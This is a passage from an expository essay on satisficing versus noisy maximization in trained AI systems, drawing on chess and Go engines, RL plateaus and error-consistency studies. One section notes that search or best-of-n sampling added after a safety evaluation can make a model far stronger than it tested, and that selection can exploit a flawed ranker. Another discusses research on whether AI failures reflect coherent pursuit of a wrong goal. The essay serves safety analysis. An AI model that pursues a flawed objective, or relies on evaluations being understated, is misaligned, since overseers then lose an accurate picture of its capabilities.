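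*CHSM8* (2026), a paper about a chess network that follows written instructions on style, reports ratings between 2230 and 2580 against Stockfish for several strong recent networks playing without search. These ratings come from different games than Monroe and colleagues' tournament, so they don't show how much the field has improved since then.

### The second-choice finding

A mismatched training target can also leave a gap, since Leela's network learns from a search's visit counts but may later have to play without a search. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) trained the network rated 2374 further through self-play, with no search at any stage. A move gained probability if the network's estimate of the result improved after it. After 2,000 training steps, the highest-rated version was 16.6 points stronger, with a margin of error of 8.3, and its puzzle accuracy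 had risen from 93.9% to 94.7%.

The network's size did not change, so part of its shortfall must have come from its training. But the gain is small, and Miłosz and colleagues warn that picking the best of many versions probably exaggerates it.

On 100,000 puzzles, which together required 231,739 moves, the original network chose a wrong move 6,840 times. In 71% of those cases, the correct move was its second choice. Further training corrected 29% of these second-choice cases, 11% of the cases where the correct move ranked third, and about 5% where it ranked fourth or fifth. It corrected none of the 186 cases where the correct move ranked sixth or lower, and none of the 390 in which the original network gave the correct move a probability under 5%.

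The network usually ranked moves much better than its single wrong choice would suggest. This fits noisy maximization, in which a good move narrowly loses to a slightly overrated one. It doesn't fit a satisficer that found the solution acceptable but not the move actually played, since that agent would have played the solution. But near misses could also come from a consistent bias, such as the preference for safe moves that other researchers found in the late layers of a related Leela network.

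Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, found a similar pattern in a network of 270 million parameters that learned to copy Stockfish's top move. On 1,000 ordinary positions, the network's move was Stockfish's first choice 56.3% of the time, among the top three 79.5% and among the top five 86.6%. A player choosing at random from 30 legal moves would pick one of the top three 10% of the time.

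The same network matched the engine's first choice more often, 70.5% of the time, in puzzles where every other move is considerably worse. This is the expected direction if more serious errors are rarer. But rank is a crude measure of how serious an error is, because the third-best move in an ordinary position may be almost as good as the best, and the engine's order among equal moves means little.

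In the experiments of Miłosz and colleagues, the original network did much worse on harder problems. It found 99.9% of checkmates in one move, 98.8% in two, 92.6% in three, 77.2% in four and 58.0% in five. Longer solutions give the network more chances to make a mistake, but that explains only part of the decline, because 58.0% over five moves is about 90% per move, still well below the 99.9% for mates in one. Every forced mate wins the game, so the best move is worth the same at each length, but it is harder to calculate. Limited ability is the natural explanation, although in some positions the network may have chosen a different winning move instead of a long mate.

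Some of a policy's shortfall comes from how a program uses its output. Miłosz and colleagues sampled moves from the original network's probabilities and found that lowering the sampling temperature in positions with a nearly certain result raised its rating by 361 points, without any change to the network.

### Adding search

Search usually improves play by much more than the further training did. Leela is modeled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, and both programs use Monte Carlo tree search. In each simulation, the search follows a line of moves that looks promising or that it has rarely tried. When it reaches a new position, the network estimates the chances of winning from there, and the search uses this estimate to update the value of every move on the line. The program usually plays the move that the search visited most.

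In their tournament, Ruoss and colleagues had both systems choose moves in three ways: by playing the policy network's top-rated move, by trying every legal move and picking the one that led to the best estimated position, or by running 400 simulations.

| System | Policy network alone | Best estimated position after one move | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
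| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Search added 693 points to AlphaZero's policy network and 566 to Leela's.

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) gives a longer curve for one small network of 6.3 million parameters. With the same weights throughout, its rating against an older version of Stockfish was 1,658 without search, 2,456 with 100 simulations per move, 2,925 with 1,000, 3,114 with 10,000 and 3,251 with 100,000. Each tenfold increase in simulations raised the rating by less than the one before, from 469 points for the first to 137 for the last.

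Search doesn't always make up for a weaker network. In matches reported by *CHSM8*, another chess model, ChessLFM, raised its rating from 1687 to 2001 by using its own search, but took about 30 times as long per move. Two CHSM8 networks with a single pass per move still finished 50 to 70 points ahead of ChessLFM with search.

Marino and colleagues added a kind of search to policies for simulated robots. Their iterative policy starts with a provisional distribution over motor commands and refines it, rather than outputting a final one at once. At each step, it computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change would most improve the objective. A network then takes the state, the current distribution and this gradient, and returns an improved distribution. The policy repeats this step five times before each action.

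The iterative policies matched or beat the ordinary ones on every task. On a simulated running robot, training with five steps instead of one or two generally improved performance and reduced the estimated amortization gap. Giving the policies trained with five steps five more steps improved their estimated objective further, though each extra step helped less than the last.

These results are weaker evidence about a finished policy than the chess ratings are, because the amortization gap mattered mainly during training. It limited which actions the policies tried, so the iterative policies had learned from different experience.

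### The best of n samples

The simplest form of search draws several actions from a policy, evaluates them and keeps the best, as the earlier agent did with n random plans. Those plans had evenly spread values, but the same formula holds for any policy if one ranks each possible action by its quantile, the fraction of the policy's samples that are worse, and assumes that there are no ties. The quantile of a random sample is then equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n independent samples is below u only if all n samples are, which has probability uⁿ. The average quantile of the best sample is therefore

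∫ from 0 to 1 of u · n · uⁿ⁻¹ du = n/(n + 1)

On average, a single sample falls at the 50th percentile, the best of 9 at the 90th, and the best of 99 at the 99th.

An agent that accepts the first sample above quantile c averages (1 + c)/2, just as the earlier satisficer with a level of 8 averaged 9. Increasing n helps such an agent only while it might still find no acceptable sample. The table compares the two for c = 0.8, assuming that a satisficer takes the best sample it saw if none is acceptable.

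| Maximum number of samples | Average quantile, best of n | Average quantile, first above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.746 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.881 |
| 30 | 0.968 | 0.900 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.900 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.900 |

The agents are almost indistinguishable with three samples, so an experiment with a small n provides little evidence about whether an agent has an aspiration level. Both columns also flatten as n grows, so evidence for an aspiration level would be a curve that flattens while clearly better options are still available.

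The formula describes quantiles, not values. Moving from the 90th to the 99th percentile may be worth a great deal if a few actions are much better than the rest, or almost nothing if the top tenth are about equal. The formula also assumes that the evaluator ranks samples correctly. If the evaluator makes errors, the sample it ranks highest will tend to be one it overrates.

### The argmax that search brings with it

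A search that picks the move with the highest value maximizes because its programmers wrote it to. The improvement it produces is therefore weak evidence about whether the network alone was satisficing or maximizing noisily.

Suppose three moves have winning chances of 60%, 58% and 20%. A satisficing policy that accepts any chance above 50% might play each of the first two half the time. A softmax policy might play the three moves 60%, 38% and 2% of the time. If an accurate search that examines all three moves is added to each policy, both will play the first move every time. The shortfall disappears in both cases, although only the satisficing policy had an aspiration level.

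The middle column of the AlphaZero and Leela table shows how much an argmax can add without a deep search. Trying each legal move and choosing the one that led to the position with the highest estimated value improved on the policy network by 215 points in AlphaZero and 126 in Leela. For the strongest network of Monroe and colleagues, the same change raised the rating from 2374 to 2466. The programmers' loop over legal moves used information that was already in the value outputs but that the policies had not used.

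A better test of the network alone is to change the network and keep the outer procedure fixed, as Ruoss and colleagues did with three network sizes. The search results do show that a system's shortfall can shrink a great deal while its network stays the same.

### Plateaus in reinforcement learning

Language models trained on rewards can stop improving well below the best possible score. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They trained models on math problems with checkable answers and tracked the share of correct attempts on 1,000 problems kept out of training. Their method had no penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the compromise between reward and reference policy described earlier could not explain why a model stopped improving at a low score.

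The pass rate followed an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start of training, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C is the computation spent on training, C_mid is the amount that achieves half of the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. For the best method and a model of 8 billion parameters, A was 0.61. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of the longest run closely predicted the results up to 100,000 hours.

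The reward distinguishes only correct answers from incorrect ones, so when the model stopped improving at a ceiling of 61%, the 39% of attempts that failed did not meet any standard the reward could have taught it to accept. Engineering choices unrelated to any such standard also moved the ceiling. Higher numerical precision in the final layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison, although the change made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the other improvements were in place. Larger batches of problems and room for longer reasoning raised the ceiling too. A much larger model had a considerably higher ceiling and overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the smaller model's training computation.

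Khatri and colleagues themselves wrote the training procedure's rule for what was good enough. Once the model solved a problem in at least 90% of its attempts, they dropped that problem from later rounds. This raised the overall performance ceiling because more computation went to problems from which the model could still learn.

Part of the plateau probably comes from problems the model almost never solves. The method compares 16 attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all 16 fail, their scores are equal and none is reinforced. When each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, this happens in 98.4% of groups. The maximum reward is above the plateau, but training rarely produces a signal that would move the model toward it.

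The fitted curve is designed to have a ceiling, so a good fit doesn't prove that more training can't improve the model further. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* that the reliability of such predictions depends on the training problems and the subject of the test.

Cheng and colleagues also measured how training changes what a model can find with many attempts. If a model solves problem x with probability R(x) on each attempt, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

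1 − (1 − R(x))^N

Pass@N is the probability that at least one of N sampled answers is correct, averaged over a set of problems. In most of the comparisons, particularly in mathematics, training raised Pass@1 but lowered Pass@1024.

This can happen even though more attempts never lower the chance of solving a given problem. Suppose a test has two problems, and a model solves one half the time and the other 1% of the time. Its Pass@1 is 25.5%, and its Pass@1024 is almost 100%. If training raises the first probability to 90% and lowers the second to zero, Pass@1 rises to 45%, but Pass@1024 falls to 50%. Training has then reduced the shortfall when the model answers once, but increased it when someone can check many answers and keep a correct one.

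Training can also increase the share of problems a model solves when given many attempts. On a planning task called BoxNet, training raised one model's Pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and its Pass@1024 from 34.0% to 51.0%. The starting model must have had almost no chance on most of these problems, because a uniform 3.8% chance would have given it a Pass@1024 of practically 100%. A plateau in Pass@1 therefore doesn't mark the limit of what a model can produce, because Pass@1 measures only single attempts.

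### Imperfect optimization as a safeguard

In the chess results, larger networks, a better architecture and added search all reduced the shortfall, and nothing in the results suggests a level at which the systems stopped looking for better moves. An AI system with a flawed objective may do less harm if it falls short of the maximum, but these results give little reason to rely on that shortfall.

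Search is the most troublesome of these changes for safety testing because someone can add it after the test. An evaluation of Braun's network alone would have rated it 1,658, but the same weights play at 3,251 with 100,000 simulations per move. Sampling is even easier to add, since anyone who can draw 1,000 outputs and rank them will get one that is, on average, at the 99.9th percentile by that ranking. If the ranking is flawed, the chosen output may score so well because of the flaw.

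Training a network to solve puzzles better can make it play worse. In a control experiment, Miłosz and colleagues trained the original network directly on puzzle solutions. Its accuracy on new puzzles rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, cutting its shortfall on that measure by almost half, but its playing strength fell by 258 points, and it scored only 22% in a match against the original. The researchers attribute the decline to training on a fixed set of positions instead of those that arise in the network's own games.

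Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the policy tries, so it may not make a harmful action common if the policy almost never takes it. Similarly, further training by Miłosz and colleagues never recovered a winning move that had started with a probability below 5%. But Cheng and colleagues found that 12.7% of one trained model's answers used a method that appeared in none of the starting model's 16 answers to the same question. Many of those methods may not have been new, since a method with a 5% probability is absent from 16 samples 44% of the time. Training can therefore make a behavior common even if a small test of the starting model would probably have missed it.

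A limit that designers set on purpose is easier to test. For example, Marino and colleagues needed a heavier penalty on uncertain estimates for their stronger optimizer. They computed two estimates of each action's value, lowered the result when the two disagreed, and raised the weight on disagreement from 1 to 2.5. Too high a weight makes the estimates so pessimistic that training suffers, but designers can measure that harm and adjust the weight when they improve the optimizer.

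## Whether the errors are random or systematic

A trained network with a sampling temperature of zero is deterministic. If it blunders in a chess position, it will make the same blunder every time it is given that position. Noisy maximization attributes an agent's errors to chance, so anyone who calls this blunder noise has to say what varies.

A chess network might overrate a knight move in one position and underrate a similar move in another, with no discernible pattern. A random utility model treats each error as an independent random draw, although the position fully determines it. That description is fair unless errors in similar positions tend to go in the same direction, in which case they are systematic and will not cancel out over more games.

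Two training runs on the same data can also produce networks with somewhat different errors, because training usually starts from random parameters and takes the examples in a random order. The straight-line policy in the three-state example has no noise of this kind, because every run ends with the same w.

Finally, a language model can give different answers to the same question when its output is sampled. Taking the most common of many answers removes this randomness, but the error remains if the model gives one wrong answer more often than the right one.

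| What varies | What the variation shows | What averages it out |
|---|---|---|
| The situation | Whether errors lean the same way in similar situations | Many situations, if the errors have no common direction |
| The training run | How far errors depend on chance during training | Combining several separately trained networks |
| The sampled output | How much one network's choice changes on repetition | Voting over many samples, or a lower temperature |

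### Splitting a language model's errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how language models' errors vary across sampled outputs. They wanted to know whether the failures of advanced AI will look like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal or more like industrial accidents. They split the expected error on a question into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

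Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the scatter of answers around that average. The main measure, "error-incoherence", is the share of total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if the average answer is right, so all the error is scatter.

Statisticians usually compute this split across training runs. Hägele and colleagues instead kept each model fixed and drew at least 30 samples per question. On two of the benchmarks they also changed the worked examples at the start of the prompt, so the variance there partly reflects changes in the input.

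They tried several versions of the split and got similar results. The version based on squared error is the easiest to work out by hand. Write each answer as a list with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. Let p be the probability of the right answer, and C the probability that two wrong answers to the same question coincide. The expected squared error is then 2(1 − p), the squared bias is (1 − p)²(1 + C), and

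variance share = 1 − (1 − p)(1 + C)/2

A model that is right 40% of the time and otherwise always picks the same wrong option has a variance share of 40%. If its wrong answers are instead spread evenly over three options, the share is 60%. The share also rises when the model is right more often and its wrong answers stay equally concentrated, so a model can become more "incoherent" on a single question just by becoming more accurate.

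The multiple-choice tasks were GPQA, which has difficult science questions, and MMLU, which tests general knowledge. In SWE-bench, models repaired real software, and the researchers recorded which automatic tests the repaired code passed. A set of safety questions covered topics such as the model being disconnected. The models were Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. All were released in 2025 and are now well behind the best models.

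On all these tasks, models were less consistent on the questions where they reasoned longer or took more actions. Those questions also tend to be harder. To separate length from difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the samples for each question at the median length. The longer samples had a much higher variance share than the shorter ones but about the same accuracy.

Longer reasoning may not be what causes the scattered errors. With a larger reasoning budget, variance made up a slightly smaller share of the error for every model except Sonnet 4. Perhaps a model reasons for longer than usual on a question when it is already undecided between answers. Another explanation, suggested in the LessWrong post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, is that a long argument can plausibly justify more of the answer options than a short one, whichever model writes it.

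On MMLU, larger Qwen3 models were more accurate on questions of every difficulty. The share of their error due to variance fell on easy questions and rose on the hardest ones, though the rise was noisy. Bias shrank at a similar rate at every difficulty level, while variance shrank much more slowly on hard questions.

### Networks that imitate an optimizer

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a direct optimizer. The task was to find the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function,

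f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b)

where b is the lowest point and the matrix A makes the bowl 50 times more sharply curved in one direction than in another. A hand-written program walked downhill from random starting points in steps of fixed length. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, learned to predict each step from the current point, writing the numbers out digit by digit. The researchers then let each network run by itself from new starting points, with every predicted step determining the next input.

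Larger networks got closer to the lowest point. Their bias fell much faster with size than their variance did, so variance made up a growing share of the error even as the total error shrank. Hägele and colleagues concluded that the networks learn the correct objective sooner than they learn to pursue it steadily over many steps.

The smaller networks eventually lost the correct path and stalled, which also reduced their variance. The larger networks had the same training target and went further, so the smaller ones stalled because of limited ability, not because they had reached a distance that counted as good enough.

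### Criticism and replies

In the most detailed criticism, the LessWrong post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM objected that the measure is only a proportion. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost entirely incoherent even though it is almost always right, and that should not reassure anyone who fears it will pursue a harmful goal. RobertM also argued that coherence stayed the same or increased with size in most of the experiments, and that the small networks' bias in the bowl task came from a lack of ability rather than a tendency to pursue something else.

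In a reply, the research team accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and proposed the more precise name "cross-sample error-consistency". Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, apologized for sloppy parts of the accompanying blog post and revised it, but defended the paper. Sohl-Dickstein said that the results on model size are complex but show that more capable models are not consistently more coherent in their errors, and that the link between coherence and task length is very robust. Sohl-Dickstein added that a model whose wrong goals vary from one run to the next is less dangerous than one that always pursues the same wrong goal.

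RobertM's objection about ability matters most here. In this split, bias means any error that remains after averaging over samples. A wrong goal can cause bias, but a network too small to follow the right path also has it.

### Errors that voting leaves in place

Other experiments have found many errors that repeated sampling does not remove. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked nine models short questions about science and trivia. They took each model's most probable answer and 15 random samples, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. As models grew, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, but self-consistent errors remained about as common or became slightly more common. This agrees with Hägele and colleagues' finding that variance made up a shrinking share of the error on easy questions.

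Written reasoning can make a model's mistakes more alike. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without reasoning, using the same parameters. Across five benchmarks, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model on GPQA, the probability rose from 0.65 to 0.77. Reasoning also made the models right more often, so the difference could have come from comparing errors on different questions. But the effect remained when the comparison was limited to questions that both modes got wrong at least twice, in all nine cases with enough such questions.

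This need not contradict the finding that longer reasoning goes with more scattered errors, because Althoubi compared reasoning with no reasoning, while Hägele and colleagues compared longer reasoning with shorter. C and the variance share can also rise together. Suppose reasoning raises the chance of a right answer from 40% to 70% and C from 0.65 to 0.77. By the formula above, the variance share rises from 51% to 73%, even though the wrong answers are more alike.

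Some errors recur across separately trained models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. Tan and colleagues found much less overlap. When a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer to a question, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model repeated that error on only 9.6% of those questions. The figures are not directly comparable, because the larger Llama model presumably knew many of the answers, while the Colombian figure counts only models that failed. Still, an error can evidently be stable in one network without being common to all.

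The direction of errors can also be evidence that they are systematic. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested whether models could predict the effects of real policies. Voting over ten repetitions raised accuracy only from 79.6% to 80.5%. In one group of cases where the policy had increased an outcome, 72% of the wrong answers predicted a decrease rather than no significant change. The models seem to have followed an intuitive theory that gave the wrong direction for the effect.

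However, a stable answer doesn't always reflect a stable belief. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong on 28% of a set of GPQA questions for every person who ran it, even though their prompts differed. But when the researchers shuffled the answer options for 48 questions, the content of the model's most common answer stayed the same in only 56% of them. Part of the consistency therefore came from the order of the options. Sampling the same prompt again would not have revealed this, because the order would have stayed the same.

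### Why variance does not identify noisy maximization

The earlier example of three actions worth 10, 9 and 2 shows why variance can't be equated with noisy maximization, or bias with satisficing or a wrong goal. Here the error on each choice is the value lost, and the table splits the average squared loss into squared bias and variance.

| Agent | Average loss | Bias² | Variance | Variance share |
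|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficer, level 8, random search order | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Satisficer, level 8, always examines the 9 first | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0% |
| Softmax, temperature 2.16 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.08 | 81% |
| Maximizer that always overrates the 9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0% |

A satisficer with a random search order varies between the two acceptable actions, worth 9 and 10, and also loses half a point on average. The share of its error that comes from variance depends on how often it finds the 10 first, not on its standard for what is acceptable. If it always finds the 9 first, it has the same bias and variance as a maximizer with a fixed mistake in its estimates.

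The variance share also depends on the sampling temperature, which is set outside the network. The earlier policy with a penalty for leaving its reference policy chose the 10 about 25% of the time and the 9 about 75%, so its variance share is 25%. At a temperature of zero, it always chooses the 9 and the share drops to zero, with the same parameters.

The multiple-choice benchmarks could not have detected satisficing. Each question has one right answer and the scoring treats all the others as equally wrong, so no answer can be good enough without being the best.

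### Learned inference and base rates

Limited capacity can also cause systematic errors. Gershman (2022), in *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity*, proposes that the brain stores a model of how hidden causes produce observations, along with a learned mapping from observations directly to their probable causes. The mapping is a form of amortized optimization, like the encoder that turned images into hidden numbers. Gershman discusses work by Dasgupta and colleagues (2020) in which learned mappings of limited capacity neglected base rates (how common each cause is to begin with), and what they neglected depended on their training.

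A small example shows how this can happen. The log-odds that a patient has a disease are the sum of two terms:

log-odds after the test = log-odds from the base rate + log-odds from the test result

Suppose a network can use only one of the terms. In training, both terms average zero and vary independently, with a variance of 0.25 for the base rate and 4 for the test result. Using the test result alone leaves an average squared error of 0.25, while using the base rate alone leaves 4. Training will therefore produce a network that ignores base rates.

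A patient from a population where 1% have the disease tests positive. Positive results are nine times as common among the sick as among the healthy, so the probability that the patient is sick is about 8%, but this network outputs 90%. If base rates had varied more than test results in training, the network would have output 1%, the base rate, regardless of the test result.

Like the straight-line policy's errors, these are systematic but would disappear with more capacity, because a network that could represent both terms would add them.

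But this kind of approximation error differs from random utility noise. Under noisy maximization, an error is rarer the more utility it loses. The limited network errs most on patients unlike those in its training data, even if a wrong answer about them is especially harmful, unless the training objective gave those cases extra weight.

### A chess network's preference for safe moves

A larger example comes from the puzzles in which Leela's policy network finds the winning move in a middle layer but then plays a different one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* found a clear pattern in these failures. The solution involved a sacrifice, a temporary loss of material, in 87.3% of the puzzles, and 76.9% of the correct moves gave check. In 68.3% of the puzzles, the network played a quiet move instead. In 63.4%, the winning move still ranked first just before the last step of the final layer.

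To find out how the later layers changed the policy, the researchers computed the policy each layer would produce if the layers after it contributed nothing. They then measured how much each policy's moves tended to improve features such as the safety of the player's own king. The policies from the early and middle layers favored attack, and those from the late layers gave more weight to safety.

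To test whether the weight given to the opponent's threats caused the failures, researchers reduced that weight by altering the network's internal state just before the final layer. This recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, gaining 519 solutions and losing 129. Alterations in random directions helped much less. The change also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it did more than restore solutions that later layers had overridden.

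Lin and colleagues traced a similar case in the newer Leela network. In the position where the network gave a mating queen move a probability of only 28.8%, removing a white pawn that plays no part in the mate raised the move's probability to 91.7%. Switching off the component that detects this pawn had nearly the same effect. They concluded that the network had overvalued defensive considerations, though this is a single position.

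The preference for safety could reflect an aspiration level, with the network choosing the safest move among those that keep a good enough chance of winning. In the puzzles, the other moves are much worse than the solution but don't necessarily lose, so some of the failures could fit this description. A good test is whether the network abandons the winning move only when the quiet move also keeps a winning position. If it abandons the winning move just as often when the quiet move throws away the win, it has no such level.

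The preference is a bias relative to the training target, which strongly favors the winning move in these puzzles. In 77.5% of the puzzles, the next-to-last layer's policy was closer to that target than the final output was.

Yet a preference for safety may be sensible in ordinary games, because the network's look-ahead is sometimes wrong. Suppose a sacrifice wins every time if the look-ahead is right and 10% of the time if it is wrong, while a quiet move wins 65% of the time. The sacrifice is better only if the look-ahead is right more than 61% of the time. If it is right in 40% of such positions in ordinary play, the sacrifice wins only 46% of the time. In a puzzle, the sacrifice always works because people selected the position for that reason, so choosing the quiet move lowers the chance of winning by 35 percentage points.

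Some of the evidence supports this reading. In a tournament between the policies of the different layers, the full network was rated 2268 and the next-to-last layer only 1670, so the final layer greatly improves play overall even though it causes many of these failures. But it must do much more than add caution. Miłosz and colleagues also trained a network on puzzles alone, and it solved more puzzles but played worse, which suggests that habits that fail in puzzles can be useful in games.

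The policy had to choose a move in a single pass, without the value ratings, which the researchers got by running the network again on the position after each move. The policy could therefore have had reason to hedge even though those ratings were usually higher for the winning move. Short checkmates are harder to explain as hedging. Almost half of the puzzles end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two, where a modest amount of reliable look-ahead should leave little to hedge against.

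A hedge against unreliable look-ahead should weaken as the network's look-ahead improves, while a stable aspiration level should not change. A bias will probably last until training includes positions that expose it. Miłosz and colleagues conjecture that training on the results of games played without search restores some of the winning moves that late layers demote. The solution is often their own network's second choice, which fits this conjecture, but they did not examine the network's layers.

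Search corrects much of Leela's caution during play, because it tries the sacrifice and evaluates the result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* argues that language models trained on sampled chains of reasoning lack this correction. If such a model learns a preference that keeps it from ever trying the approach that works, that preference could therefore survive a great deal of training without being a standard for what counts as good enough.

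## Indifference among good outcomes, and rewards that stop rising

A saturated reward, which stops rising once an outcome is good enough, can also make a maximizer behave like a satisficer. In the earlier example with three actions worth 10, 9 and 2, an agent could be trained on a reward of 1 for any value of at least 8 and 0 for anything lower. An agent that maximizes this reward perfectly has no reason to prefer the 10 to the 9. If it breaks the tie at random, it makes the same choices as the satisficer with a level of 8 and has the same shortfall of 0.5. More capacity won't remove that shortfall, and raising the best action from 10 to 14 won't change the choices. By both of the tests described earlier, this agent is a satisficer, even though it always gets the maximum reward.

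### Won positions in chess

Ruoss and colleagues trained their chess networks on labels with this property. Stockfish normally scores a position in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and they converted the score to a winning chance:

win% = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 · centipawns))

When Stockfish finds a forced mate, it reports the number of moves to checkmate instead of a score. Ruoss and colleagues labeled every such case as a 100% chance of winning, however long the mate. They also divided winning chances into 128 equal steps, and by their formula any advantage of more than about 13 pawns falls into the top step.

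In a game against a person rated 2145, the network with 9 million parameters could have forced checkmate in three moves, starting with a knight check, but it played a different knight check that led to mate in five. The network has no record of its earlier moves, so it might switch to another winning plan on the next turn. Ruoss and colleagues found that it sometimes failed to finish games it was winning overwhelmingly, and that it could draw or lose them because small risks of a mistake add up. For example, with a 0.5% chance of spoiling the win on each move, 60 unnecessary moves would spoil about a quarter of the wins. They suggest this failure to finish won games as one possible reason why their largest network had a lower rating against programs than against people, who tend to resign when they are clearly losing.

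The program evaluated every legal move and played the one with the highest predicted value. It did not stop at the first winning move it found, though someone watching these games might think that the network accepts any winning move. The two knight checks had the same correct label, so only small prediction errors could put one ahead of the other.

The labels, however, overstated the network's own chance of winning. A forced mate is worth 100% only to a player who will carry it out without a mistake. Suppose the network finds each necessary move 98% of the time and any error spoils the win. After the first move, it then completes a mate in three 96% of the time and a mate in five 92% of the time. Choosing the slower mate has no shortfall by the labels but lowers the network's chance of winning by four percentage points. The difference would be smaller for a more capable network, which would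 make fewer mistakes later, but its training would still not favor the faster mate.

Ruoss and colleagues fixed the problem outside the network. If the network and Stockfish both rated the network's top five moves above 99%, the program played the one Stockfish rated highest.

### Points given up in Go

The board game Go is won by the player with more points, and White usually receives 7.5 extra points for moving second, so the smallest possible win is half a point. When DeepMind trained its program AlphaGo through play against itself, the reward depended only on whether it won, not on the margin. In 2017, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player, by half a point in the first game of their match. Tom's Hardware's *'AlphaGo' AI Scores Narrow Win Against Ke Jie, World's Top 'Go' Player* reports that DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis explained the result by saying the program gives less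 priority to winning by large margins.

A program can win narrowly without satisficing. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, suggested that experts saw positions in AlphaGo's earlier match against Lee Sedol as balanced because they were counting territory, while the program was steadily increasing its chance of winning. After AlphaGo lost the fourth game, he conceded that the close games might instead be a side effect of its search method.

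Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, measured the effect on a small nine-by-nine board. Leela Zero, an open-source program modeled on AlphaGo's successor, won all 200 of its games against a weak network. Their own program, SAI, used a setting that favors high scores and won 194 games against the same opponent. Two strong amateurs then scored 20 wins by each program without knowing which program had won. Leela Zero's average margin was 6.3 points and SAI's was 16.0. The amateurs found no suboptimal moves by the winner in 11 of Leela Zero's games and 18 of SAI's.

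Morandin and colleagues explain the lost points with an S-shaped curve:

winning chance = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(α + x)))

Here α is the player's expected lead, x is any bonus points, and β measures how certain the lead is. With β at 1 and no bonus, extending a lead from 0 to 1 point raises the winning chance from 50% to 73%, but extending it from 8 to 9 points raises the chance only from 99.97% to 99.99%. Errors in a network's estimates can easily be larger than this second difference, so a program that maximizes its estimated winning chance chooses almost arbitrarily between a move that leads by 8 points and one that leads by 9.

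SAI's high-score setting evaluates moves as if the game were closer than it is, where the curve is steeper. In one experiment, strong SAI networks played against themselves, and Black used a version of this setting only when its estimated winning chance exceeded 70%. Black's average winning margin rose from 11.1 to 17.0 points, while the share of games it won fell only slightly, from 30.0% to 28.7%. Without the setting, Black had been passing up points it could have taken with little or no loss in its chance of winning.

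Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022), in *Leela Zero Score*, trained a version of Leela Zero to maximize only its score margin. It lost 14 of 15 games against a strong amateur, although it had been clearly ahead several times. In balanced positions where a narrow win was possible, it repeatedly attacked to increase its margin and lost as a result. But it was also much weaker overall than the best SAI networks, so the games don't show how much the reward contributed to its losses.

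KataGo, another Go program, combines the two objectives. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the value of a final margin x as

sign(x) + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀)/b)

The first term is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second, b is the width of the board, x₀ is the margin the network currently predicts, and c sets how much the score matters. Wu first set c to 0.5 and later to 0.4. On a 19 by 19 board with c at 0.4, finishing five points above the prediction adds about 0.07, the same as raising the chance of winning by roughly three percentage points. Finishing fifty points above it adds only 0.31, so the program gains little by gambling on a huge win.

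Before each search, KataGo resets x₀ to its latest score prediction, so the next few points are always worth pursuing, however far ahead it is. This resembles Simon's house seller, who raises the asking price when offers are good, but KataGo doesn't stop searching when it finds a move that reaches x₀.

### Pass-or-fail rewards

Developers often train language models with a reward that has only two values. For example, a model writes a program, automatic tests check it, and the reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. A program that takes 40 seconds to run gets the same reward as one that takes one second, unless the tests set a time limit.

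Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, compares several attempts at the same problem, as Khatri and colleagues' method did. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The table omits the division and shows four attempts, one of which, D, fails early in training and passes later. The last column uses a different reward based on speed, which is 1.0, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6 for the four programs.

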